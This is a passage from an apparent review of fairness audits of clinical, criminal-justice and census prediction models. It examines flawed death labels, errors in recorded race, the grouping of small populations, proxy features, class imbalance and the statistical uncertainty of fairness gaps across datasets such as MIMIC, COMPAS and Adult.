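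Since Medicare mainly covers older people, an insurance gap may partly be an age gap. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), which predicts whether patients return to hospital, reports AUROC gaps of 0.011 by race and 0.030 by insurance. It attributes the insurance gap to differences in how complex patients' conditions are, "rather than algorithmic bias". Even if that is correct, the model still ranks patients in one group less accurately, which matters to anyone using it to allocate care.

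In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) reported error rates as well as AUROC on 4,400 MIMIC-IV test stays, which included 494 deaths. They had adjusted the last part of their model on equal numbers of patients from every combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The true positive rates below for the "Other" category are calculated from their subgroup counts.

| | Stays | Deaths | True positive rate | False positive rate |
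|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,997 | 304 | 74.7% | 20.6% |
| Black | 472 | 41 | 80.5% | Not reported for the whole group |
| Other | 666 | 116 | 94.0% to 97.4% | 28.2% |

The model identified a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among white patients. But only 41 Black patients died, so the 95% interval for their share runs from about 66% to 90%, and the true share could be higher or lower than that for white patients. The clearest gap, 19 points or more, is between white patients and those in the "Other" category. The model predicted death more often for patients in this mixed category, both among those who died and among those who survived. Death was also more common in the category, and the model's inputs included demographic data, so it may have learned to treat the category as a sign of severe illness.

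Combining attributes reveals more variation, but each group then contains even fewer deaths. Among Black women, the true positive rate was 94% for those with Medicare and 40% for those whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. The second figure means the model predicted two of five deaths, and its interval runs from about 12% to 77%.

These error rates are hard to compare with those of Röösli and colleagues. Both audits use a threshold of 0.5 and about 17,900 training stays from the same hospital, with similar death rates. But one model identifies about a quarter of all deaths and wrongly flags 2% of survivors, while the other identifies at least three-quarters of deaths in most groups and wrongly flags about a fifth or more of survivors. Models with such different error rates can have different equal opportunity gaps even if they rank patients equally well.

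### Missing tests carry information

Monitors in an intensive care unit can record heart rate continuously, but a blood test has to be ordered. Röösli and colleagues found that the average stay in the MIMIC benchmark had a heart rate reading in 44 of the first 48 hours and a blood pH reading in only 6. In 17% of stays, pH was missing altogether. Clinicians often check pH when they are worried about a patient's breathing or circulation, so a missing value may mean they were not worried. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* therefore preserves the pattern of missing values when creating artificial records from MIMIC-III.

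The benchmark's two formats treat these gaps differently. The neural networks can use the mask to learn that a missing test is reassuring. In the table for logistic regression, a variable with no measurements has no valid statistics, not even a count of zero, so the program fills in the training averages. A patient who never had a given test then looks like one who had it an average number of times, with average results.

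Keeping the information can improve predictions, but it also makes them depend on differences in care. Suppose clinicians order a test for 80% of the people in group A who will die, but only 60% of those in group B, because they take group B's symptoms less seriously. A model that relied only on whether the test was ordered would have an equal opportunity gap of 20 percentage points. Other inputs could reduce the gap in a real model, but it would still tend to underestimate risk in group B.

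It is unclear how much this affects MIMIC. Röösli and colleagues cite studies in which non-white patients were less likely to receive painkillers for acute pain, so unequal testing is plausible. But they report missing values by variable and hospital, not by patient group. A count by group would be useful in any audit.

Hospitals also differ in which measurements they record. Height was missing for 81% of stays in Boston and 10% at Stanford, and the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes was missing for 71% in Boston and 44% at Stanford. A model that has learned to use missing values to predict death at one hospital may be less accurate at another, which could account for some of the fall in AUROC at Stanford.

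### Treatment decisions inside the death label

Whether a patient dies in hospital depends partly on decisions about care. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* notes that patients who receive only comfort care are likely to go to a hospice, where the label doesn't count their deaths. Withdrawing life support in the hospital can increase the number of deaths counted, because some of those patients might otherwise have survived until discharge.

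Suppose 150 patients die within a month in each of two groups of 1,000. If 45 in group A and 15 in group B die in a hospice, the label is positive for 105 patients in group A and 135 in group B. A model that flagged exactly the 150 patients who die in each group would have a measured positive predictive value of 70% for group A and 90% for group B. An auditor might conclude that the model exaggerates the risk for group A. Using death within 30 days as the label would correct the error in this example, provided the hospital learns of deaths after discharge, but it would not remove the effect of withdrawing treatment.

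These decisions may well differ between groups. Earlier studies of MIMIC-III, cited by Meng and colleagues, found differences in end-of-life care between Black and white patients. In MIMIC-IV, Meng and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to receive breathing support, such as oxygen or a ventilator, and received it for less time. They could not tell how much of the difference came from discrimination and how much from differences in illness or other factors.

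Decisions to limit treatment may also make deaths harder to predict. In the Toronto study, the AUROC was 0.86 for patients with circulatory diseases but 0.75 for a category made up mainly of people receiving palliative care. If older patients choose to limit treatment more often, this could contribute to the age gap.

The label's flaws matter more if clinicians act on the predictions. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a paper on auditing clinical models, point out that a false prediction of death could lead to a premature conversation about the goals of treatment. A model that predicts death for certain patients partly because doctors stopped treating similar patients early could encourage doctors to stop early again.

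Healthcare cost is a better-known example of a flawed medical label. Roy and colleagues recount a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it used cost to represent need. Past spending on Black patients was lower, so the label made them look healthier. Death is much closer than cost to what an intensive care doctor wants to predict, but distortions in that label are harder to detect. Researchers can compare a patient's costs with measures of illness, but they can't tell from hospital records whether someone who died after treatment stopped would have survived if it had continued.

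## How race and sex are recorded, merged and dropped

All four datasets have columns for race and sex, but different people filled them in, using different lists of categories.

| Dataset | Who supplied the information | Race categories | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Survey respondents, answering an interviewer | White; Black; Asian or Pacific Islander; American Indian or Eskimo; Other | Outdated categories; no column for Hispanic ethnicity |
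| Law school | Students | Eight, including three Hispanic groups | Later versions merge them in different ways |
| COMPAS | Police or jail staff | African-American; Caucasian; Hispanic; Asian; Native American; Other | Hispanic counts as a race; no Pacific Islander category |
| MIMIC | Patients, through hospital staff | 33 entries in MIMIC-IV's emergency records | Unknown for about a tenth of stays in the MIMIC-III benchmark |

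Some of these problems come from changes in official practice. Since 1997, US federal standards have separated Asians from Pacific Islanders and put Hispanic ethnicity in its own question. Adult's data are from 1994, and Fabris and colleagues call its combined Asian and Pacific Islander class outdated in their survey of datasets. Adult also has no ethnicity column, so its Hispanic respondents are spread across the racial categories and evaluators can't compare them with other groups.

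COMPAS treats Hispanic as a race and allows one value per person, so a defendant who is both Black and Hispanic appears as only one of them. A 2024 revision to the federal standard also put race and ethnicity in a single question, but that question accepts several answers.

### Errors in court and hospital records

*Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) is the most thorough check of recorded race in US court data. It links court and prison records to census and social security data, where most reports of race came from the person or a relative. Recorded race differed between the two sources for 17% of defendants and 10% of prisoners.

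The errors are concentrated in a few groups. Courts recorded race correctly for more than 94% of white defendants and more than 96% of Black defendants, but for only 15 to 16% of Hispanic defendants, 38% of American Indians and Alaska Natives, and about a quarter of Asians and Pacific Islanders. They listed most of the defendants they misclassified as white or Black. Prisons were more accurate for Hispanic people (67%), probably because they interview new inmates and use race in housing decisions to prevent gang violence.

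Finlay and colleagues also interviewed records staff to learn why the errors persist. An officer usually notes the suspect's race in the police report, and jails, prosecutors and courts copy it. Court staff have little reason to check a field they are not legally allowed to use. Corrections require formal paperwork, and prosecutors are reluctant to contradict the original report because a defence lawyer could use the change to suggest that police had identified the wrong person.

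In Florida court data, agencies recorded only a minority of Hispanic defendants as Hispanic. ProPublica's two-year COMPAS table lists 637 Hispanic defendants among 7,214, so many others may be in the white and Black groups. This may not matter much for the usual comparison of Black and white defendants. If one in five "Caucasian" defendants was really Hispanic, and 36% of them had a new arrest, the same rate as for defendants recorded as Hispanic, the rate for the remaining white defendants would be 40.1% instead of 39.4%. The gap in base rates with Black defendants would fall from 12.1 to 11.3 percentage points. But a result for the Hispanic group could be badly wrong, because that group may be missing most Hispanic defendants.

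Hospital records show a similar pattern. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* describes a New York State hospital where collecting demographic details depends on a clerk remembering to ask and feeling comfortable asking. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* reports that some clerks have judged race from a patient's surname or appearance. It also cites a study of patients admitted to two different hospitals, in which White and Black patients usually had the same category in both, but the categories were very inconsistent for everyone else. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* surveyed 4,333 parents and found that the medical record gave the wrong race for as many as one in five children in one health system and one in nine in two others.

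None of these checks took place at MIMIC's hospital, so the error rate there could be higher or lower. The checks still suggest that comparisons between Black and white people use better data than comparisons with other groups.

Sex seems to be more reliable, at least when recorded as male or female. In the court data, agencies' records agreed with the census for over 99% of men and 98% of women. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used sex to link the records. In German Credit, a loan dataset, one column is described as combining sex and marital status, but one of its values covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using the dataset claimed to have done so.

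### Patients whose race is unknown

In the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark, the racial category with the highest death rate is "Other". *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) breaks down the category's 4,129 patients. Of these, 2,186 had no known race, and 20.3% of them died. Another 573 matched none of the standard categories, and 14.0% of them died. The death rate for the remaining 1,370 works out to about 11%, below the benchmark's overall rate of 13.2%. The apparent racial disparity therefore largely reflects whether the hospital knew a patient's race.

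A likely explanation is that patients who arrive unconscious, or die soon afterwards, can't answer questions about their race. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) also found a higher death rate among patients of unknown race at Stanford. If this explanation is right, illness severity affects both the label and the sensitive attribute. That would also help explain why the model in Al Noman and colleagues' audit predicted death so often for "Other" patients.

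Dropping patients of unknown race would remove about 444 of the 2,797 deaths in the benchmark and lower the death rate to 12.4%. Such exclusions are common in work on hospital records. *Examining multimorbidity differences across racial groups* removed everyone whose race was missing or differed between visits, and its cleaning reduced the number of patients from 22.1 million to 18.7 million. In MIMIC, *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) leaves out Native Americans because there are too few and "Other" because it is too vague, while *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) compares only 34,204 white patients with 4,640 African-American patients.

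### What broad categories hide

MIMIC-IV's emergency records include some narrower categories, such as "Asian - Chinese", but researchers usually merge them. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) kept only the first word of each of the 33 race entries and sorted the results into white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. A strict first-word rule would put patients listed simply as "Portuguese" or "South American" in Other.

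Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, placed those patients in the white and Hispanic groups instead. They used the same emergency records, with 418,000 visits by 201,000 people. To test what merging groups hides, they split four broad groups into 26 narrower ones and compared how well five risk scores predicted hospital admission, either death or rapid transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

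Performance often varied more within a broad group than between broad groups. When predicting admission, the model did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadorans. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital codes as white, had worse results than the white group on all three outcomes. For each outcome and each broad group, at least one narrower group had a false positive rate that differed significantly from the broad group's after correcting for the number of tests. An audit that finds no gap between Asian and white patients could therefore miss a large one affecting Korean patients.

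This test was incomplete because the narrower categories are unevenly filled in. The record gave only the broad category for 92% of visits by white patients, 83% by Black patients and 9% by Hispanic patients. Movva and colleagues had to treat patients without a narrower category as a separate group, so the test could not show differences among most white patients or among most Black patients.

### Eight ways to process race in COMPAS

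Simson and colleagues examined how researchers handled race in 69 publications that used COMPAS. Only 59 gave enough information to reconstruct the procedure, and these used eight different ones. In 38 publications, the researchers discarded some groups, most often keeping only African-American and Caucasian defendants. In 20, they kept everyone but merged groups. One publication used all six categories, and it was the only one to keep Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained.

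Few authors explained their choice. The count also understates the variation, because Simson and colleagues compared the procedures on one version of the file, while the publications used several.

The effect on base rates can be calculated from ProPublica's two-year table, which includes 3,251 people with a new arrest. Of these, 1,901 are Black, 966 are white and 384 belong to the other four groups.

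| Comparison | One side | Other side | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, others dropped | 51.4% of 3,696 | 39.4% of 2,454 | 12.1 |
| Black and everyone else | 51.4% of 3,696 | 38.4% of 3,518 | 13.1 |
| White and everyone else | 39.4% of 2,454 | 48.0% of 4,760 | 8.6 |
| Highest and lowest of the six groups | 55.6% of 18 (Native American) | 28.1% of 32 (Asian) | 27.4 |

Comparing Black defendants with everyone else, instead of with white defendants alone, widens the gap in rates of new arrest by only one point, because the 1,064 people in the smaller groups have a rate of 36.1%, close to that of white defendants. Comparing white defendants with everyone else lowers the gap to 8.6 points, because the second group mixes Black defendants with people who have much lower rates. Keeping all six groups and subtracting the lowest rate from the highest gives a gap more than twice the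 one between Black and white defendants, but that figure depends on only 10 Native American and 9 Asian defendants with a new arrest.

Two papers might therefore report gaps of 9 and 13 points for the same people and the same label only because their authors grouped those people differently.

### Why removing the column does not remove the information

Dropping the race or sex column leaves proxies for it in all four datasets. The clearest is Adult's relationship column, which Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) removed in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* because its values "husband" and "wife" are near-perfect predictors of sex.

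Their experiments also suggest how well sex and race can be inferred from the other columns. They tested whether an auditor who didn't know anyone's sex or race could estimate a model's demographic parity gap by inferring the make-up of the groups from other features. To imitate a changing population, they altered the mix of groups in the test data. On Adult, the best method's estimate of the gap between men and women was off by 5.5 points on average, even without the relationship column. On COMPAS, the best estimate of the racial gap was off by 16.9 points. Race therefore seems much harder to infer in COMPAS than sex is in Adult, although the COMPAS table is also smaller and had only six features.

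Those six features were age, the charge, prior offences and three counts of juvenile offences. The criminal history counts are the most likely proxies for race, since they partly reflect where police make arrests. Bao and colleagues quote a former New Orleans public defender who said she learned little from three past arrests if the defendant was a Black man, because police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", but saw them as a bad sign for a white man. If she was right, the same count indicates a different level of risk for each group. A model without the race column can't account for this difference and will tend to overestimate the risk for Black defendants.

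In the law school data, test scores and college grades are related to race but only weakly to sex. MIMIC has many possible proxies. Language, insurance and age are all related to race. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, for example, the median age was 67 for white patients and 60 for African-American patients. A diagnosis of prostate cancer reveals a patient's sex, and height, when recorded, is a strong clue to it. Models that read clinical notes have further possible proxies for race, since *Write It Like You See It* (2022) found detectable differences between notes about patients of different races.

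A proxy can also be a legitimate predictor. Age is related to race in MIMIC, but a model of hospital admission that ignored age would be much less useful. Licoppe and colleagues trained an admission model with and without the race column and averaged the results over 50 runs. The AUROC was almost identical, at 0.839 with race and 0.838 without. But including race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 points for white patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients.

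In these records the hospital admitted 43.4% of white patients and 28.6% of Black patients, a gap of about 15 points. If the model with race reproduces that gap, dropping the race column narrows the gap in predictions to about 10 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining gap comes from features such as age and symptoms. Whether dropping race is an improvement depends on why the admission rates differ. The model with race learned to repeat a disparity if Black patients were less likely to be admitted than equally ill white patients. But if their illnesses were less serious in ways the other columns don't record, the model without race overestimates their need for admission.

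### Attributes that evaluations leave out

Race and sex dominate fairness research partly because the data include them. Simson and colleagues suggest reasons why evaluations leave out religion and disability. European data protection law restricts the use of religious and health data, and US law limits what employers can ask about disability. Many censuses do not ask about religion. Researchers may also avoid disability because it covers so many conditions that a single yes-or-no column would be misleading.

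Simson and colleagues reject the argument that race already captures much religious discrimination, because racial and religious discrimination can compound each other and because the US government has classified people from the Middle East and North Africa as white. A comparison of Black and white people would therefore count any discrimination against Muslims from those regions within the white group. The 2024 federal standard adds a separate category for people from these regions, but this does not change datasets collected earlier.

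Property differs because the information often exists but researchers use it for other purposes. Adult's label is income, so it makes little sense to compare a model's predictions across income groups. In credit datasets, wealth is usually an ordinary input. Simson and colleagues suggest that people see wealth as earned and are therefore less inclined to treat it as grounds for protection. MIMIC offers more options for comparing groups than the other three datasets. According to Meng and colleagues, earlier work on it compared patients by insurance and language as well as by ethnicity, sex and age, and its diagnosis codes could identify people with some disabilities.

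Studying combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, requires no new columns, but the groups quickly become small. ProPublica's smaller COMPAS table has 6,172 defendants, including 549 Black women, 82 Hispanic women and two Asian women. A 10% test set would contain about 55 Black women. At the table's overall base rate, about 25 of them would have a new arrest, and the true positive rate for Black women would be calculated from those 25. For Hispanic women, it would be calculated from about four. Even in MIMIC-IV, American Indian and Alaska Native patients account for only 0.3% of the 160,016 emergency visits in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, or about 480 visits before dividing them by sex.

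### The case for merging groups

The main argument for merging or dropping small groups is that their estimates are unstable. The rate of new arrests among the 18 Native American defendants in COMPAS is 56%, but its 95% interval runs from about 34% to 75%. For the 32 Asian defendants, the interval runs from about 16% to 45%. The intervals overlap, so the 27-point gap in the table above could be largely due to chance, and a ranking of models by such gaps would mostly reflect noise.

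Groups are also merged or dropped because many mitigation methods handle only two. Of the seven earlier methods that *FairSplit* lists, five work only with two groups, and nobody has tested the other two with more. *FairSplit* accepts any number of groups, but its guarantee, an upper limit on a version of the demographic parity gap, weakens when one group is small. The limit includes a factor that can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the data. This factor is at most about 3.5 with only Black and white COMPAS defendants, but it can reach about 567 with all six groups, because Native Americans make up 0.25% of the table.

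Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups can be unstable and that "there is no easy way around this". They argue that evaluators should keep these groups and report the uncertainty, for example with a confidence interval for each. They also want authors to say whether a method works with more than two groups, instead of presenting the two-group case as a notational convenience.

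Reporting each group separately with an uncertainty interval is the better default for measuring disparities. An average for "Other" is more stable than separate rates for Asian and Native American defendants, but it reveals little about either group. Separate results can also be informative when the dataset is large enough. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis over 1,000 random splits of the data to estimate the uncertainty, and still found clear differences for groups of only a few hundred patients. COMPAS is too small for this, and readers can see that from the wide interval for its Native American defendants, whereas they cannot tell from a two-group table that these defendants were in the data.

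## Class imbalance and small groups

A group's true positive rate is calculated only from its members who have a positive label. If positive labels are rare or the group is small, that can be a handful of people, even in a table with 20,000 rows. When classes are imbalanced, a model can also have high accuracy and small measured gaps between groups while hardly ever predicting the rarer label.

### How uneven the labels are

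| Dataset and label | Positive, overall | Positive, by group | Accuracy of always predicting the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, new arrest, as published | 45.1% | Black 51.4%, white 39.4% | 54.9% |
| COMPAS, new arrest, corrected | 36.2% | Black 42.8%, white 30.2% | 63.8% |
| COMPAS, new violent arrest | 16.2% | Black 21.1%, white 12.0% | 83.8% |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | 24.8% | Men 31.3%, women 11.4% | 75.2% |
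| Law school, passed first time | 88.6% | White 91.9%, Black 61.4% | 88.6% |
| Law school, passed eventually | 94.8% | White 96.7%, Black 77.6% | 94.8% |
| MIMIC, death in hospital | 13.2% | Men 13.0%, women 13.5% | 86.8% |

The figures for Adult and for violent arrests are based on *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, which drops incomplete rows. Class imbalance can differ substantially between groups in the same dataset, as in the law school data.

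Analysts choose which label counts as positive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) codes COMPAS defendants as positive if they were *not* arrested again. Its equal opportunity gap therefore compares people without a new arrest, which other papers would call a gap in false positive rates. If the outcome were violent rearrest, this coding would base the measure on 84% of defendants instead of 16%.

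### A model that predicts the same label for everyone

Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, point out that a constant prediction is right for 75.4% of the people in their Adult test set. It also has perfect individual fairness, a measure of how consistently a model gives similar people the same prediction. If the model predicts a low income for everyone, the demographic parity gap, equal opportunity gap and equalized odds difference are all zero, because the share predicted positive, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are zero for both sexes. Positive predictive value is undefined because there are no positive predictions. Only accuracy differs between the sexes, at 89% for women and 69% for men.

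*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* fitted a logistic regression to each of 15 datasets. On three of them, which cover credit card defaults, hospital readmissions and results in online courses, the model predicted the same label for everyone. This made the fairness gaps between groups zero, and the survey lists those zeros as the best values.

Its model for Adult identified only about 30% of high earners of either sex and was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than a constant prediction. Its demographic parity gap between men and women was 5.6 points, while Balagopalan and colleagues, who also used logistic regression on Adult, measured 17.5 points. The 5.6-point gap comes from a model that makes few positive predictions for either sex.

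COMPAS shows the same effect when the label changes. With any new arrest as the label, the survey's logistic regression had a demographic parity gap of 34.0 points between Black and white defendants and an equal opportunity gap of 39.4 points. With violent arrests, the gaps were 6.6 and 18.3 points. But the violent-arrest model identified 18% of the Black defendants who had a new violent arrest and none of the white defendants who did, which is the largest possible disparity when measured as a ratio.

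One safeguard is to report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is 50% for any model that predicts the same outcome for everyone. Ranzato and colleagues trained decision trees to be both accurate and individually fair. On Adult, their tree's accuracy was 1.9 points lower than that of an ordinary random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), but its balanced accuracy was 8.4 points lower. On German Credit, they report 99.5% individual fairness for a tree with two possible outcomes. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 71% for approving everyone.

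### How the measures behave when a label is rare

These examples depend on particular models. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) looks for properties that hold for any model or dataset. It describes a dataset with two ratios. The imbalance ratio, P/n, is the share of people with a positive label, and the group ratio, n_p/n, is the share of people in the protected group.

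The confusion matrices of two groups together contain eight counts. For a dataset of 56 people, there are 553,270,671 ways to choose eight counts that add up to 56. The researchers generated them all, calculated six fairness measures for each, and studied how the values were distributed at different ratios. They chose 56 because it is divisible by eight and the results fit in their computer's memory.

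The equal opportunity gap between two groups depends only on the numbers of true positives and false negatives in each group. If the dataset has two people with positive labels, there are ten ways to distribute them among these four counts. Six ways (60%) put both people in the same group, which leaves the other group without a true positive rate and the gap undefined. Two (20%) give a gap of zero, and two give a gap of 100 percentage points. With 28 positive labels, there are 4,495 ways, of which 2.3% give a gap of exactly zero and 1.3% leave it undefined.

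| Measure | Possible values when one label is rare | Chance of a gap of exactly zero | When it is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap; demographic parity gap | Still many | Almost constant | Only if a group is empty |
| Equal opportunity gap | Few | Higher when positives are rare | Few positives, or a very small group |
| False positive rate gap | Few | Higher when negatives are rare | Few negatives, or a very small group |
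| Gaps in positive and negative predictive value | Fewer | Higher when either label is rare | A very small group |

All six measures shift with imbalance, but the accuracy and demographic parity gaps shift least. When the groups differ in size, the distributions of the gaps in predictive value also become skewed, so one group is more likely to appear favoured even before anyone has trained a model.

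Brzezinski and colleagues then checked these results with real classifiers. They drew subsets of 1,100 people from Adult and varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99%, keeping equal numbers of men and women and the same base rate for both. They trained six common types of model on each subset, with 50 random splits into training and test data. The accuracy and demographic parity gaps were the most stable. The equal opportunity gap became erratic when high earners were rare, and the false positive rate gap did so when low earners were rare. The gaps in predictive value were even less stable. Changing the share of women instead had much less effect.

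The small counts explain the erratic results. At 1%, a subset has 11 high earners, so a test set with a third of the data has about four, or two of each sex. The true positive rate for women can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The enumeration gives equal weight to every combination of counts, including those of models that are nearly always wrong. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and also acknowledge that 56 people is few enough to exaggerate how often gaps are zero or undefined. Stability is also not a sufficient reason to prefer a measure. The demographic parity gap is stable partly because it doesn't depend on the label, which is also why it can't be used to distinguish a useful model from a constant one.

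### Sampling error in a typical test set

With thousands of people, the measures are rarely undefined, but they can still be too imprecise to use. The standard error of a difference between two true positive rates is

√[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ],

where p_A and p_B are the rates and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people with positive labels in the test set. About 95% of measured gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

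A 10% test set from the MIMIC benchmark has about 2,114 stays. If men account for 55% of them, the death rates in the table above give 151 deaths among men and 128 among women. The benchmark model that Röösli and colleagues audited identified 25.5% of deaths. If the true rate is the same for both sexes, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is 5.2 points, so a single test set could show a gap of 10 points in either direction by chance.

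Papers often report a gap without its sign, so chance differences never cancel out. For this model, the average reported gap would be about 4 points even with no true difference between men and women. The test set would have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant gap if the true gap were about 15 points.

Demographic parity can be estimated more precisely because it uses everyone in the test set. If the model flags 5% of patients, the standard error is about one point. But Balagopalan and colleagues report a MIMIC gap of only 1.4 points, which could arise by chance in a single test set of this size.

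Few students in the law school data fail, so the false positive rate (the share of students who never pass but were predicted to pass) is the less reliable measure. The next table applies the formula to a 10% sample of the 23,086 students in Wightman's results. It uses the error rates of the survey's logistic regression, which correctly predicted a pass for 99.6% of white students who passed and 91.0% of other students who passed, and wrongly predicted a pass for 89.4% of white students who failed and 47.5% of other students who failed.

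| Comparison with white students | Students behind the group's rate | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black students, true positive rate | 106 who passed | 2.8 |
| Black students, false positive rate | 31 who failed | 9.8 |
| American Indian students, true positive rate | 9 who passed | 9.5 |
| American Indian students, false positive rate | 2 who failed | 36 |

For American Indian students, one changed prediction moves the true positive rate by 11 percentage points, and the formula is unreliable with so few people. Only 19 of the 107 American Indian students never passed. About one random split in seven would put none of those 19 in the test set, which would leave the false positive rate undefined.

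Cross-validation, which rotates the test set until every row has been tested once, can reduce this error. On MIMIC, it would use all 2,797 deaths and cut the standard error of the gap between men and women to roughly 1.7 points. It would help less for the smallest racial groups, because the law school data contain only 19 failures from those groups.

### Tests that adjust to group size

A fixed cut-off, such as treating gaps below 10 points as acceptable, doesn't account for any of this. Ferrara and colleagues instead use a statistical test of whether the true demographic parity gap between a group and everyone else is zero. The method also appears in Ferrara's 2026 thesis.

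The test counts positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, a standard large-sample test, with the same kind of standard error as above. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible combinations of rates as equally likely, updates this with the counts, and draws many plausible gaps from the result. If the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

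The researchers also calculated how large a group must be for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a model gives half of all people a negative prediction, the test shows a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least nine members get one. If the model gives 90% of people a negative prediction, the group must have at least 35 members, all with negative predictions. In smaller groups, no result could count as evidence of a disadvantage. Ferrara calls this range of group sizes the "no-power zone", and class imbalance enlarges it.

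A statistical test was compared with a 10-point cut-off on COMPAS and Adult, using 20 random splits and groups defined by race, age and sex. For one small COMPAS group, the cut-off flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the test flagged none. For one large Adult group, the cut-off missed a gap of less than 10 points that the test found statistically significant.

If a test finds no violation in a group of ten people, that is not evidence that the model treats them fairly. In a very large group, the test can detect a gap too small to matter. The test would also report a violation for a perfect model of Adult, because men and women have different base rates. The three attributes in COMPAS define 36 groups at their finest level, and testing each group at the 5% level could produce one or two false alarms even if the model had no disparities.

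### Splitting an error gap into bias, variance and noise

Sampling error in the test set affects how well an evaluator can measure a given model. The choice of training data adds another source of variation, because a different sample would have produced a different model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this from other causes of unequal error rates. They imagine training the same kind of model on many samples and divide each group's average error into three parts:

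- Noise (N) is the error that would remain with the best possible use of the available features.
- Bias (B) is the extra error of the typical prediction, meaning the one that most of the models make, compared with the best possible one.
- Variance (V) is the effect of individual models departing from the typical prediction. It can be negative, because a model that departs from a wrong prediction is right.

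The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

More training data reduces variance, a more flexible model can reduce statistical bias, and only new features can reduce noise. If noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their errors only by using new features or by adding bias or variance. Many mitigation methods in effect add bias or variance, which makes predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict. Chen and colleagues consider that hard to justify in medicine while better data are still obtainable.

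The researchers tested the approach on Adult with a random forest that did not use sex as a feature. The false negative rate was 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, with a margin of error of 6.4 points for women. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%, which means that much of the gap at the smaller size came from variance. The researchers extrapolated the trend and estimated that unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Ding and colleagues similarly found that a much larger census table did not close the gap between Black and white people.

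Adding new features might help more. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the rates were 54% for women and 46% for men. The researchers suggest that the features predict managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could narrow the gap.

"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" used clinical notes from 25,879 patients in MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. Error rates differed between ethnic groups. Differences in death rates could not fully explain this, because Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. The gaps were larger within some diagnoses, such as cancer, where error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More training data reduced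 errors for every group and narrowed some of the gaps.

Nobody can observe noise directly, which is the method's weak point. Estimates of the lowest achievable error for men in Adult ranged from 10% to 19% with one technique and from 0.1% to 4% with another. Both techniques gave lower estimates for women, so the direction of the difference between men and women is more certain than its size.

### Variation between training runs

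In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regressions on different random samples of the COMPAS training data to study how variance affects individuals. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant, but they split evenly on another, so that defendant's prediction depended entirely on which model someone used.

They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict negative and B₁ predict positive, it is

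1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

Self-consistency equals 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. If 90 of 100 models agree, it is 0.82. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The distributions were almost identical for white defendants and all others. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

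Cooper and colleagues then combined 101 models by majority vote and withheld a prediction if self-consistency was below 0.75. They found that most benchmarks were "close-to-fair" under this procedure before any mitigation, though Adult was one of two exceptions. Even with no predictions withheld, the average gap in false positive rates across their COMPAS models was 2.1 points. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported in earlier papers came from testing only a few models, because the gaps varied widely between models.

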